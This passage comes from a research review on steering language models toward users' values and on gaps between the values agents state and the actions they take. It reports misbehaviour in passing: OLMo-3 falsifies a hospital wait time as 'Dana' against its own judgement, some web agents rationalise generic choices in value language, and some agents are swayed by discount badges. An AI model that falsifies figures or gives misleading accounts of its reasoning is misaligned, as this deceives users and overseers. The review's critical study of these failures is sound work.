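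The judgements moved in the expected direction for most values, but by very different amounts. Lowering security shifted them by 61 points in Qwen3 8B but by only 11 to 12 in the other two models. For power, only one of the three shifts was statistically reliable. Lowering conformity moved all three models' judgements slightly in the wrong direction, although it had changed their survey answers as intended. The measure also gives half credit for probability that moves to the remaining verdict, usually "neutral", so a model that became equally less likely to blame and to excuse the writer would get a positive score without favouring either side.

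### Selecting the values that matter for a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh aim to give advice that reflects the user's priorities, rather than to predict what a person thinks or would do. They start with responses to the 57-item PVQ from a nationally representative sample of 959 US adults. Each person's profile has 19 centred scores, one for each value in the refined theory.

The tests used 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values that can come first, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. This is a good way to test whether a method works for unusual people, but the averages don't describe a typical group of users, because people who put dominance first count as much as people who put caring first.

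Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle conflict. In one, a photographer or writer has a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but leaving for it would disrupt medicine deliveries to three elderly neighbours and the night feeds of a sister's newborn twins. Each scenario ends with an open question, such as how to think about what matters most.

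Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations to see how often such conflicts arise. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained a conflict between values. The count excludes conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of task, so the true share of conversations with value conflicts is probably higher.

A user's most important value may have nothing to do with the question. The program therefore calculates

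s_v = u_v · r_v

for each value v, where u_v is the user's centred priority and r_v is the value's relevance to the question. A language model sets r_v to 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest products become the targets. The table works through the residency with invented numbers, which fit the published description of one user's priorities.

| Value | Priority | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
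| Achievement | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Self-direction: action | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Power: resources | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hedonism | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Security: societal | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The targets are achievement and self-direction, as in the published example. Control over resources has the highest priority in the profile, but it is only partly at stake. The program also selects up to two relevant values with negative priorities, in this case societal security, and prompts the model to rank them below the targets.

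Multiplying priority by relevance normally excludes values with zero relevance, but it works badly for values whose priority is below the user's average and therefore negative. Suppose dependability has a priority of −0.9 and a relevance of 0.5, while tradition has a priority of −0.6 and a relevance of 1. The products are −0.45 and −0.6, so dependability ranks higher even though it is less relevant and the user cares less about it. An irrelevant value, with a product of 0, would rank above both. As printed, the formula can therefore select a target value unrelated to the question whenever fewer than two relevant values have positive priorities. Restricting the choice to relevant values would prevent this.

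### Prompts, steering vectors and adapters

Once the program has two targets, it can influence the reply in three ways, alone or together. In every case, the model's basic instructions are to recommend one course of action in two to four sentences, without naming any values.

The simplest method is to prompt the model with the names and definitions of the two targets and the lower-priority values, and ask for advice consistent with the targets. Unlike re-ranking, this affects how the model writes the reply.

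Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took pairs of short replies to the same scenario, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't, and recorded the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The main direction in which the activations differ gives a steering vector for that value. During writing, the program adds the vectors for the two targets to the activations in several middle and later layers:

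h ← h + α(v₁ + v₂)

Here h is the layer's activation, v₁ and v₂ are the two steering vectors, and α sets the strength. A small α has little effect, and a large one tends to make the text incoherent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose a setting that balanced expression of the targets against reasoning quality.

The third method trains one adapter for each value. An adapter is a small set of weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. Each adapter is trained on about 137 pairs of longer replies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the reply that expresses the value more likely, relative to the other reply, than it was under the original model. For each question, the program combines the adapters for the two targets.

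Adding vectors or adapters assumes that their effects simply add up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that two values in tension might partly cancel each other. Using more than two values tended to weaken the effect of each and make the text less coherent.

### How closely the replies matched the profiles

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities, using only the values relevant to the scenario. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if five values are relevant and the reply's order matches the user's except that the first and third values are swapped, and so are the fourth and fifth, the correlation is 0.5.

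The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 132 scenarios held out of training. The logic column gives GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the reasons in Llama's replies supported the recommendation.

| Method | Rank correlation, Llama | Logic, Llama | Rank correlation, Qwen3 8B | Rank correlation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
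| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Two target values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Steering vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | – |
| Steering vectors and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | – |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | – |
| Adapters and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | – |

Age, gender, party and ethnicity did not help. The full profile helped, the two-target prompt helped more, and combining that prompt with adapters worked best. For Llama, the eight methods rank in the same order on a second measure, which also accounts for how strongly the reply expresses each value.

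The experiment tested each scenario with all 152 profiles, so it includes the persona swap that was missing from LIGHT. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected profiles that differed from one another, and a method that changed the replies in the same way for everybody could have raised the average correlation only as far as the profiles resembled one another. The rise from 0.131 to 0.522 must therefore mean that the replies depended on the user's profile.

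Poole and Jahanbakhsh say the two-target prompt did better than the full profile because it selects relevant values and contrasts them with less important ones. Their ablation, a test with one component removed, suggests that the contrast was essential. Removing the list of lower-priority values left only the two most important relevant values in the prompt, and the correlation on a subset of the data fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as for the full profile of 19 scores.

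The adapters' advantage may also be smaller outside the experiment. They were trained on ten scenarios for most of the same 132 value pairs that appear in the test, and the same kind of language model wrote both sets of scenarios. The detectors in the ValueEval contests lost much of their accuracy when the type of text changed, and real requests for advice may differ just as much from these scenarios. The prompt avoids this risk because it needs no training. On Qwen, the prompt alone reached 0.541, and the adapters added only 0.052.

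The four prompting conditions ranked in the same order with Gemini, but their scores were lower. Poole and Jahanbakhsh couldn't test the other methods on Gemini because steering vectors and adapters require access to the model's internals.

### Users who put power or achievement first

The results were weakest for several of the more self-interested values. With adapters and the prompt, Llama's correlation was 0.41 for users who put dominance first and 0.43 for those who put achievement first, compared with 0.61 for those who put nature first. This is probably because language models usually prefer other values. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which models favoured universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and opposed power and achievement.

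Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe self-enhancement values as the hardest to steer. Power did have low final scores, but it improved more than average. Users who put dominance first started at −0.04 and gained 0.45, and those who put control over resources first gained 0.52, compared with an average gain of 0.39. Achievement gained only 0.32, so it fits their description better.

Simply giving an agent the full profile serves these users badly. The full-profile prompt raised the correlation for dominance to just 0.04, while the two-target prompt raised it to 0.23. Developers may not want to close the remaining gap, because advice that fully served a user's wish for dominance could harm other people.

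### Expressed values or repeated definitions

The prompt defines the target values, and the model that rates the replies also receives value definitions, so a reply can score well by paraphrasing the prompt. In the residency example, the adapters and prompt together produced a reply that mentions the user's "drive for personal achievement and freedom to direct your own path" and says the grant offers a chance to "demonstrate significant competence". This wording resembles Schwartz's definitions of achievement as personal success through demonstrating competence, and of self-direction in action as the freedom to determine one's own actions.

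The full-profile reply to the same scenario wrongly lists "face-to-face relationships" among the user's lower priorities. The profile gave a low score to face, the value of protecting one's public image, and the model apparently misread the word as referring to in-person contact.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh instructed the rating model not to count the name of a value, or a close variant, as evidence, and to judge the recommended actions and the reasoning. But this rule doesn't cover paraphrases of a value's definition, which the model can mistake for reasoning.

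The steering vectors and adapters used without the value prompt provide better evidence against mere repetition. There were no definitions to copy, yet Llama's correlation still rose from 0.131 to 0.336 and 0.377. However, GPT models decided which training replies expressed each value, and another GPT model rated the results, so they might share a bias toward phrases that human readers would consider unimportant.

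Human readers saw a small difference between replies written with no personal information and replies written with the two-target prompt. Fifty-one people rated both kinds of replies on the same scale from 1 to 6.

| Values rated | No personal information | Two-target prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

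Only the target values rose, as intended, and the rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). But it was only 0.19, less than 4% of the scale's range. The prompt also told the model to give some of the other relevant values lower priority, yet people saw no fall in these values as a group. This seems inconsistent with the ablation, where much of the improvement in automatic scores depended on that instruction. The falls may have been too small for people to notice, or rises in some lower-priority values may have offset falls in others.

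People's ratings correlated 0.48 with the automatic ones. That is respectable for a judgement on which people often disagree, but it probably overstates agreement on the values relevant to the scenario. Half the values people rated were irrelevant, and any reasonable rater would score those lower. The reported rank correlations use only the relevant values, which are harder to rank.

The human value ratings also left out replies from the adapters, the most successful method, so the only evidence that those replies express the right values is automatic. The human raters saw the definitions, so they too could have rewarded paraphrases of them. A stricter test would remove the definitions' wording from two replies written for different profiles and ask readers which profile each reply suits.

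### Weaker reasoning and advice a user might not want

The automatic judge's logic rating for Llama fell from 4.00 to 3.41 with adapters and the prompt. When 52 people rated a sample of replies, their average rating fell only from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the automatic judge penalises self-interested advice even when the argument is sound. The smaller fall in the human ratings supports this, but the human raters agreed barely more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0.10), so neither set of ratings is precise.

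Some of the fall is clearly real. In the residency example, readers could find fault with the reply produced with both steering vectors and the prompt whatever their own values, because it warns that staying with the residency might mean missing the chance to create something important, then recommends the residency.

The study doesn't test whether users would follow the advice, prefer it or be glad of it later. Leaving this out is defensible, because people can have many practical reasons to reject advice that fits their values. But a high correlation with the profile isn't evidence that the advice is good for the user.

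The residency scenario shows why. The model recommended staying at home when it had no personal information or only demographics, while all the methods that used the profile recommended leaving. But the person also says they don't want to treat their community as a stepping stone, which is more specific evidence of what matters to them now than a general questionnaire. Someone who habitually puts achievement first might want an adviser to point out what they are likely to overlook. Poole and Jahanbakhsh themselves also warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive even when the adviser wants to sell something.

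### Effects on values that nobody meant to change

Steering a model on one value can also change others. Chen and Shen (2026) looked for such effects in *Value Alignment Tax*, using 29,568 combinations of a scene, a value and an action that either serves or violates the value. Four language models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after steering. The steering prompts used two, four or eight example decisions to encourage security or to discourage power, hedonism or stimulation.

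For each value, Chen and Shen calculated how much its score changed in each scenario. They then computed R_uw, the rank correlation between the changes in values u and w. If discouraging power lowers achievement in the same scenarios in which it lowers power, their correlation is positive. For the ten Schwartz values, the overall "tax" is

√(Σ R_uw²) / √10

with the sum running over all pairs. Correlations of either sign increase it, whether or not the changes are desirable. A rise in conformity alongside security would count, although Schwartz's theory predicts that the two go together. The measure describes how far values move together and doesn't say whether anything has gone wrong.

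Chen and Shen conclude that interventions with similar effects on the target value can have quite different side effects, which they measure as a "tax". With GPT-4o-mini, two examples discouraging power had an effect of 0.12 on the target and a tax of 0.14. With DeepSeek-V3.2, four examples had an effect of 0.11 and a tax of 0.09. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most closely tied to the others, which suggests that steering an agent towards one of them would often shift its other values too.

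The reported figures for prompting are small, though, between 0.09 and 0.15. The formula as printed could never give less than 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself, so Chen and Shen presumably left out these self-correlations. If so, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between two different values.

The tax also hardly depends on how far the target moved. Across Gemini's twelve main prompting results, the effect on the target ranged from 0.20 to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.11 and 0.13. If steering caused most of the joint movement, we might expect stronger steering to produce more of it. Comparing two runs of the same unsteered model would show how much joint movement occurs without steering, but Chen and Shen don't report such a comparison.

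Steering also sometimes moved the targeted value itself in the wrong direction. Examples meant to reduce GPT-4o-mini's emphasis on stimulation increased it, and two forms of training meant to strengthen a small Qwen model's emphasis on security weakened it on average. A designer who checks only that training has finished, or that the prompt names the right value, would miss both failures.

In one of Chen and Shen's examples, set at a crowded health fair, a model first chose to guide families to the services and watch their children. After steering against power, it avoided directing anyone and waited quietly while the families managed alone, so the steering also removed much of the help. Chen and Shen selected this case because the change was large, so it doesn't show how common such side effects are. People who rated the replies in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study saw almost no average change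 in values outside the two targets, which suggests that a carefully worded prompt can keep side effects small.

Training may carry a greater risk. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to express particular values were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without such training. They attribute this to the models following those values, which can make harmful text worse. On standard safety tests, however, these models were only slightly riskier than models fine-tuned for other purposes, so much of the increase on those tests may come from fine-tuning in general.

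## Whether agents act on the values they are given

A language model can write advice that fits a person's values and still make choices that don't fit those values when it acts for that person. A value-action gap is a mismatch between the values an agent states or receives in its instructions and the values its actions serve. To look for this gap, researchers need choices they can classify, such as which headphones an agent puts in a shopping basket.

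### Shopping for Sarah

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four web agents on replicas they built of six websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Airbnb. A web agent is a program in which a language model reads a page and then clicks or types. The agents attempted 14 everyday tasks, such as buying milk, booking a flight and picking a coffee shop to work from. Three of them ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the fourth was OpenAI's Operator.

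Each agent acted for Sarah, a 30-year-old who cares about one thing, which varied across twelve personas. In six of them it was a value: universalism, conformity, tradition, frugality, convenience or innovation. Only the first three are on Schwartz's list. In the other six it was a more concrete preference, such as vegan products, luxury or cost savings. The prompt included the value or preference and its definition. In a baseline condition, the agents received only the task.

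About 76 per cent of the runs reached the final page, leaving 427 valid runs. The agent was given a value in 220 of these, a preference in 152 and neither in 55. If each agent tried each task once without a persona, there were 56 baseline runs and only one failed. Nearly all the failures would then be runs with a persona, and what the agents would have chosen in those runs is unknown.

The personas changed what the agents did. Agents with a universalism persona picked organic products and those with a tradition persona picked family-owned businesses, while the baseline agents tended to take a default option. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also compared whole runs by splitting each one into pairs of consecutive actions and measuring how much the pairs overlapped. For example, "search, filter, select, buy" contains three pairs and "search, select, buy" contains two. They share one pair, so their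 cosine similarity is 1/√(3 × 2), or about 0.41. Runs with the same persona had an average similarity of 0.17, about twice the 0.08 for runs with different personas. Both figures are low, probably because most of the comparisons are between different tasks.

### Discount badges

In six of the 14 tasks, some items carried red discount labels, gold best-seller stars or similar promotions. When agents bought headphones for Sarah, who was frugal, they consistently chose the first item with a discount label, even when comparable headphones without one cost less. One agent justified choosing a pair reduced from $107.99 to $89.99 by calling it good value for money.

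A discount badge is a surface cue for frugality. It often accompanies a saving, but a shopper who wants to spend less has to compare the prices, which were on the same page. Gebreegziabher and colleagues counted choosing a discounted item or applying a discount filter as frugal behaviour, so an agent could get credit for frugality without finding the cheapest suitable item.

The agents also chose cheap products in the baseline runs, which had no persona. On average, the headphones they chose were at the 9th percentile of price and the milk was at the 28th. The paper doesn't give these percentiles for the frugal runs, so it is unclear whether telling an agent to be frugal saved Sarah any money.

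Badges went with much shorter runs. The table gives the average number of steps, where a step is one round of reasoning and acting.

| Agent | Value, no badges | Value, badges | Preference, no badges | Preference, badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 3.50 |

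The differences are statistically reliable for every agent except Operator. But the columns with and without badges come from different tasks, and buying things on the Amazon replica took fewer steps than renting a car, regardless of badges. Gebreegziabher and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for the type of task. If each task either always or never had badges, though, no adjustment could separate the effect of the badges from the effect of the particular tasks. Running the same task with and without badges would separate them.

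Longer runs were also more often faithful to the persona. Runs whose outcome matched it took 1.77 more steps on average than runs that contradicted or ignored it. The paper calls this a medium-to-large effect, with an η² of 0.13, meaning that the degree of match would account for 13 per cent of the variation in steps. This doesn't fit the test statistic printed beside it, F(2, 424) = 6.53, which implies

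η² = (2 × 6.53) / (2 × 6.53 + 424) = 0.03

The link between the number of steps agents take and their faithfulness is real but small. It doesn't show that making agents take more steps would make them more faithful, because some tasks may have been both longer and easier to match to a persona.

### Generic choices in value language

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also read the reasoning the agents wrote before each action. Agents with a value persona mostly connected the value to something on the page, such as by looking for long-established cafés because Sarah cares about tradition. In other runs, the agent mentioned the value but then did what it might have done for anyone, which the paper calls rationalisation. One agent with the tradition persona planned to look for a family-owned café, then searched for "coffee shop", filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. Another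 argued that organic milk was innovative.

Such cases are hard to interpret for two reasons. The prompt told the agents to report how they were thinking about the user's value, so they would mention it whether or not it influenced their choice. GPT-4o-mini had also already sorted the search results by relevance, price and quality, so an agent that took the first result was partly following another model's ranking.

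Some of the supposed excuses are also reasonable. The paper lists choosing longer-lasting products as one way to act on universalism, but later says that agents used a proxy when they treated a brand's durability as a sign of universalism. The headphones are a clearer failure, since frugality has a much narrower meaning when comparable products differ in price. Even there, Sarah's definition of frugality, disciplined restraint in buying things and resourceful use of what one has, would allow her to pay more for a pair that lasts.

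### Badges assigned at random

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents buy one of eight products of the same kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, shown on a page. They made 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, shuffling the positions and changing the prices, ratings and review counts. They also gave random products a badge such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", so that the badges would not depend on the task.

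They then fitted a model in which each product j has a total attractiveness U_j, and the agent buys it with probability

P(j) = e^(U_j) / Σ_k e^(U_k)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to U. This multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or 2.9, so a product's chance of being chosen rises from 10 per cent to 24 per cent. From the same starting point, the tag raises the chance to 20 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

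The model included price as −1.62 × ln(price). Adding the tag would therefore offset a 92 per cent price increase for Claude, leaving it as likely to buy the product as before, since e^(1.06/1.62) is about 1.92. The corresponding increases were 65 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 138 per cent for Gemini. These figures may be extrapolations, because the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market.

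The prompt in this experiment gave the agents no value to follow. It asked them to choose something good for a typical person, and an endorsement from the shop is some evidence of quality, so responding to it isn't necessarily a mistake. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price, and the shop's endorsement tag mattered considerably less. An explicit priority can therefore weaken a cue's effect, but position on the page still affected the choice despite the instruction to ignore it.

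Some of the overspending in the headphones task may also come from agents comparing prices poorly. When Allouah and colleagues showed agents listings that were identical except that one was 1 per cent cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick the cheaper one about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 missed small discounts in about 9 per cent of trials. Errors fell when the discount was larger.

Nudges are features of a page, such as badges and default settings, that influence choices without removing options or changing incentives. Experiments cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) suggest that agents are more susceptible than people to nudges designed for people, although *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) notes that one might expect agents to resist nudges better because they lack many human constraints. Unlike hacking attempts, nudges are something an agent will meet all the time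 on ordinary websites. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that the user bears the consequences of whatever the agent then chooses.

### Same options, different value

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested whether language models choose differently when the assigned value changes but the options stay the same. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write an action for each of the ten Schwartz values. They used these actions to make 15,000 questions, each with four options that expressed different values.

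For each question, Huang and colleagues picked one of the four values at random and asked four models to choose the option that best fitted it. The models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time, and accuracy hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test with each of the other three values as the target. An option can match only one of the four values, so a model that chose the same option whatever the target would average 25 per cent. The models' choices therefore clearly depended on the value they were given.

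In a second version, the models had to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Accuracy fell, most sharply for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 3.9 points on average and 6.6 on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance and take it as a sign that models know what a value requires but struggle to act on it.

The fall is small compared with the roughly 60 points that separate these models from one that ignores the value. It may not be an error, because someone who cares a great deal about achievement also has other values and might well put kindness first in a quarrel with a sister. A model that always picked the achievement option would be easier to score but would imitate that person less convincingly.

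More seriously, the models may not have needed to understand the values at all. In the one question the paper prints, a mother is upset that her son's father will introduce him to a new girlfriend without consulting her. The option for tradition is to remind the father of "the family traditions and values you both agreed to uphold". A program that looked for the word "tradition" would get this question right. Language models wrote the options after being given the names of the values, so other questions probably contain similar hints. The test therefore shows that the models' choices follow the assigned value when the options make their values obvious, which real products and actions often don't.

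### Stated values and chosen actions

In other experiments, researchers give the model no value to follow. They ask which values it endorses and then check whether its choices match. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combines 12 countries, 11 topics (such as work, health and religion) and 56 narrower values from Schwartz's work. For each of the 7,392 combinations, a language model wrote one action that serves the value and one that goes against it, making 14,784 actions in all.

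In the first task, Shen and colleagues asked seven models how far they agreed with the value in that setting. In the second, held in a separate conversation, they asked the models to choose between the two actions. They averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree".

The models mostly acted in line with their stated values. By raw count, their two answers differed in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The F1 scores for the match were nevertheless low, at 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

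The F1 scores are so low because they measure consistency only on the rarer answer, "disagree". GPT-4o-mini gave different answers in the two tasks in 1,144 cases. With an F1 of 0.56, it must have answered "disagree" in both about 740 times, since 2 × 740 / (2 × 740 + 1,144) = 0.56. That leaves about 5,500 cases in which it answered "agree" in both. If Shen and colleagues had calculated the F1 for "agree" instead, the same answers would have scored about 0.91.

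Neither number alone is a fair summary, because a model that agrees with nearly everything will often match itself by chance. Correcting for this gives GPT-4o-mini a kappa of about 0.47, a moderate match, and GPT-3.5-turbo one of about 0.14. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with the value and then chose the action that serves it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly erred in the other direction, endorsing the value and then choosing the action against it in 903 cases.

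Part of the remaining gap may come from mislabelled actions. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88 per cent to be correct expressions of the value. Wrong labels on the other 12 per cent could produce a fair number of apparent contradictions.

Other examples are contradictions only if read uncharitably. In one of the paper's examples of risk, a model rejects social power at work in India but chooses to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. Most managers do this routinely, including those who dislike power. Similarly, in the example of disloyalty, the model endorses loyalty to a religious group in the United States but prefers openly criticising members it disagrees with to supporting them unconditionally.

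Forcing a choice between two actions hides this kind of nuance, so *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer that the actions in a dilemma were equal or that it depended. It used only the remaining answers to rank a model's preferences.

### The same gap in people

People's choices don't follow their stated values closely either, partly because, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes, stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and what sounds good to others.

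Huang and colleagues had 47 Americans and 10 language models fill in the 40-item PVQ and answer the Reddit questions without an assigned value. They then correlated the importance of each value in the survey with how often the respondents chose options expressing it. The correlation was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

That is no evidence that people are more consistent. Each correlation compares only ten values, so a result of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The people also gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time when a question was repeated with its options reordered, and choices that unstable can't match any set of values very closely.

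The options probably affected the choices too. Individual people differed a lot from one another, but the average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, most likely because some options were better advice than others. Sitting down with the boy's father to clarify their agreement is sensible whatever one's values, so a person who values pleasure or tradition can choose it without acting against those values.

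This comparison is a better excuse for a model that doesn't act on its own survey answers than for an agent that doesn't act on its user's. Sarah may be inconsistent about money, but if she tells an agent to be frugal, she presumably doesn't want it to copy her lapses.

### Reasoning before acting

If an agent takes the first option it sees, an obvious remedy is to ask it to think first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tested this with 4,941 requests for advice. A model first marked each of the ten Schwartz values as something to encourage, discourage or stay neutral about when advising the user. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of written reasoning. A language-model judge identified which values each reply encouraged or discouraged. The table shows, for a sample of 500 requests, how well the replies matched the model's own markings, as an F1 score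 averaged over the three labels.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the match worse for three of the four models and better for Gemini. All the differences are statistically reliable but small. On the paper's other measure, where going from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step, GPT-4o's immediate replies were off by a total of about 3.4 steps across the ten values, compared with about 3.6 after reasoning.

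The measure also counts a reply as neutral toward any value it doesn't address. A model that marks six values as worth encouraging and then writes a short reply that addresses only two loses points on the other four. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of the reply, which the paper calls suppression. This may sometimes be a failure to act on a value, but it can also be the result of sound reasoning, if the model considered the value and decided it didn't matter much in that case.

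Correcting the finished reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* describes a system that compares the values in a text with the model's stated values and rewrites the text where they differ. Two rounds of rewriting the reply raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577, while two rounds of rewriting the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The system used the same value detector as the final test, so its rewrites were partly fitted to that test. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten replies 65 per cent of the time, excluding ties. This is modest support for checking what an agent is about to say or do, as re-ranking does, rather than relying on its reasoning.

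Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested whether small open models act on their own moral judgments, and found that reasoning helps them do so. The models faced 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral norm is tempting. In one, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait was 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus that pays for her job only if the wait is below 30. Each model judged what Dana should do and, in a separate conversation, chose as Dana. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, judged that she should report 38 minutes, but as Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

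Each scenario also had a twin with the temptation removed. In 19 per cent of the 136 scenarios where OLMo-3 sometimes gave in or clearly contradicted itself, it usually chose an option it had judged wrong, but it also did so in 10 per cent of the twins. About half the apparent gap therefore came from random variation and the different ways of asking, rather than from temptation. The model gave its judgement after reasoning but had to act with a single letter. None of the other experiments on stated values described here has such a control, so their gaps may be inflated in the same way.

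The effect of temptation also depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Of two models built on the same version of Llama, Meta's own gave in to temptation against its judgement slightly more than in the twins, while Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, showed no detectable difference.

For the two models with a gap, Reblitz-Richardson then compared the effect of reasoning about what was at stake before acting with that of restating the situation at similar length. Reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong option by 0.08 for OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually hit the length limit, and by 0.35 for Meta's Llama. The comparison rules out the possibility that any extra text would have had the same effect.

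The two studies may disagree because they elicited the stated values differently. In *Principled Under Pressure*, the model reasoned before judging, so when it also reasoned before acting, it produced the two answers in more similar ways. In *Pseudo-Deliberation*, the model apparently marked its values without reasoning, so reasoning before the reply made the two processes less similar. The studies also measured different outcomes. Choosing the wrong option from a list contradicts a stated value more clearly than leaving that value out of a paragraph.

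Reasoning doesn't necessarily lead an agent to act on the value a user would care about most. In another 264 scenarios, following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, and the only way to prevent the harm was to break the rule openly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose to protect the person in 54 per cent of cases when it answered immediately, and in 25 per cent when it reasoned first.

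## Value priorities over whole tasks

Most tests of whether agents act on their values look at a single choice, such as picking one option from a list. Even the agents that shopped for Sarah took only about three to six steps. On a longer job, an agent makes many small decisions, and any one of them may not show which values it prioritizes. To measure its priorities, researchers have to score the whole sequence of actions, usually with a language model.

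### How Agent-ValueBench works

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 4,335 tasks in 394 environments. Each environment is a small program that keeps records and gives the agent tools for searching and changing them. Language models wrote the environments and tasks, and psychologists checked all of them and repaired or rewrote the faulty ones.

Every task contains a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention. Suppose an agent has to fill a cancelled appointment at a clinic. One patient has waited for months, but a long-serving colleague wants the same slot, so fairness conflicts with loyalty. For each task, the benchmark has one reference action sequence per value, with checkpoints that mark the observable differences between the two sequences.

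DeepSeek V3.2 turned the checkpoints into a rubric, a weighted list of questions about what the agent did, and then scored each run with it. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. If w is a question's weight and y the points earned, the score for a value is

A = 10 · Σ w·y / (2 · Σ w)

Suppose two fairness questions in the clinic have weights of 2 and 1, and the agent earns 2 points on the first and 1 on the second. Its fairness score is 10 × 5 / 6, or 8.3. If it earns 0 and 1 on two loyalty questions with the same weights, its loyalty score is 1.7, so fairness scores higher than loyalty on this task.

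A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, turns these wins into an order of priorities. It gives each value v a positive strength θ_v such that

P(v beats u) = θ_v / (θ_v + θ_u)

If fairness beats loyalty in 15 of 20 tasks, its fitted strength is three times loyalty's, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 15/20 = 0.75. A tie counts as half a win for each value. The model can also estimate results for pairs of values that were never compared directly. If loyalty is twice as strong as purity, then fairness is six times as strong as purity and should beat it with a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

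The benchmark covers 28 psychological questionnaires with 332 dimensions. Pairing dimensions within the same questionnaire gives 4,457 possible pairs, slightly more than the number of tasks, so there is apparently about one task per pair. One dimension has a score of exactly 10.0 for 12 of the 14 models and no score for another, as one would expect if it appeared in a single task. A list of five values has ten pairs, so its order would depend on about ten tasks, and a different result in one of them could move a value up or down a place.

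Many of the dimensions also aren't values in Schwartz's sense. Some of the questionnaires measure personality or personality disorders, with dimensions such as anger and cognitive problems.

### Default priorities

Dong and colleagues first ran 14 models, most of them current in spring 2026, without giving them any values to follow. Among Schwartz's values, security ranked in the top three for 10 of the 14 models. Self-direction and universalism also tended to rank high, while benevolence, conformity and hedonism tended to rank low.

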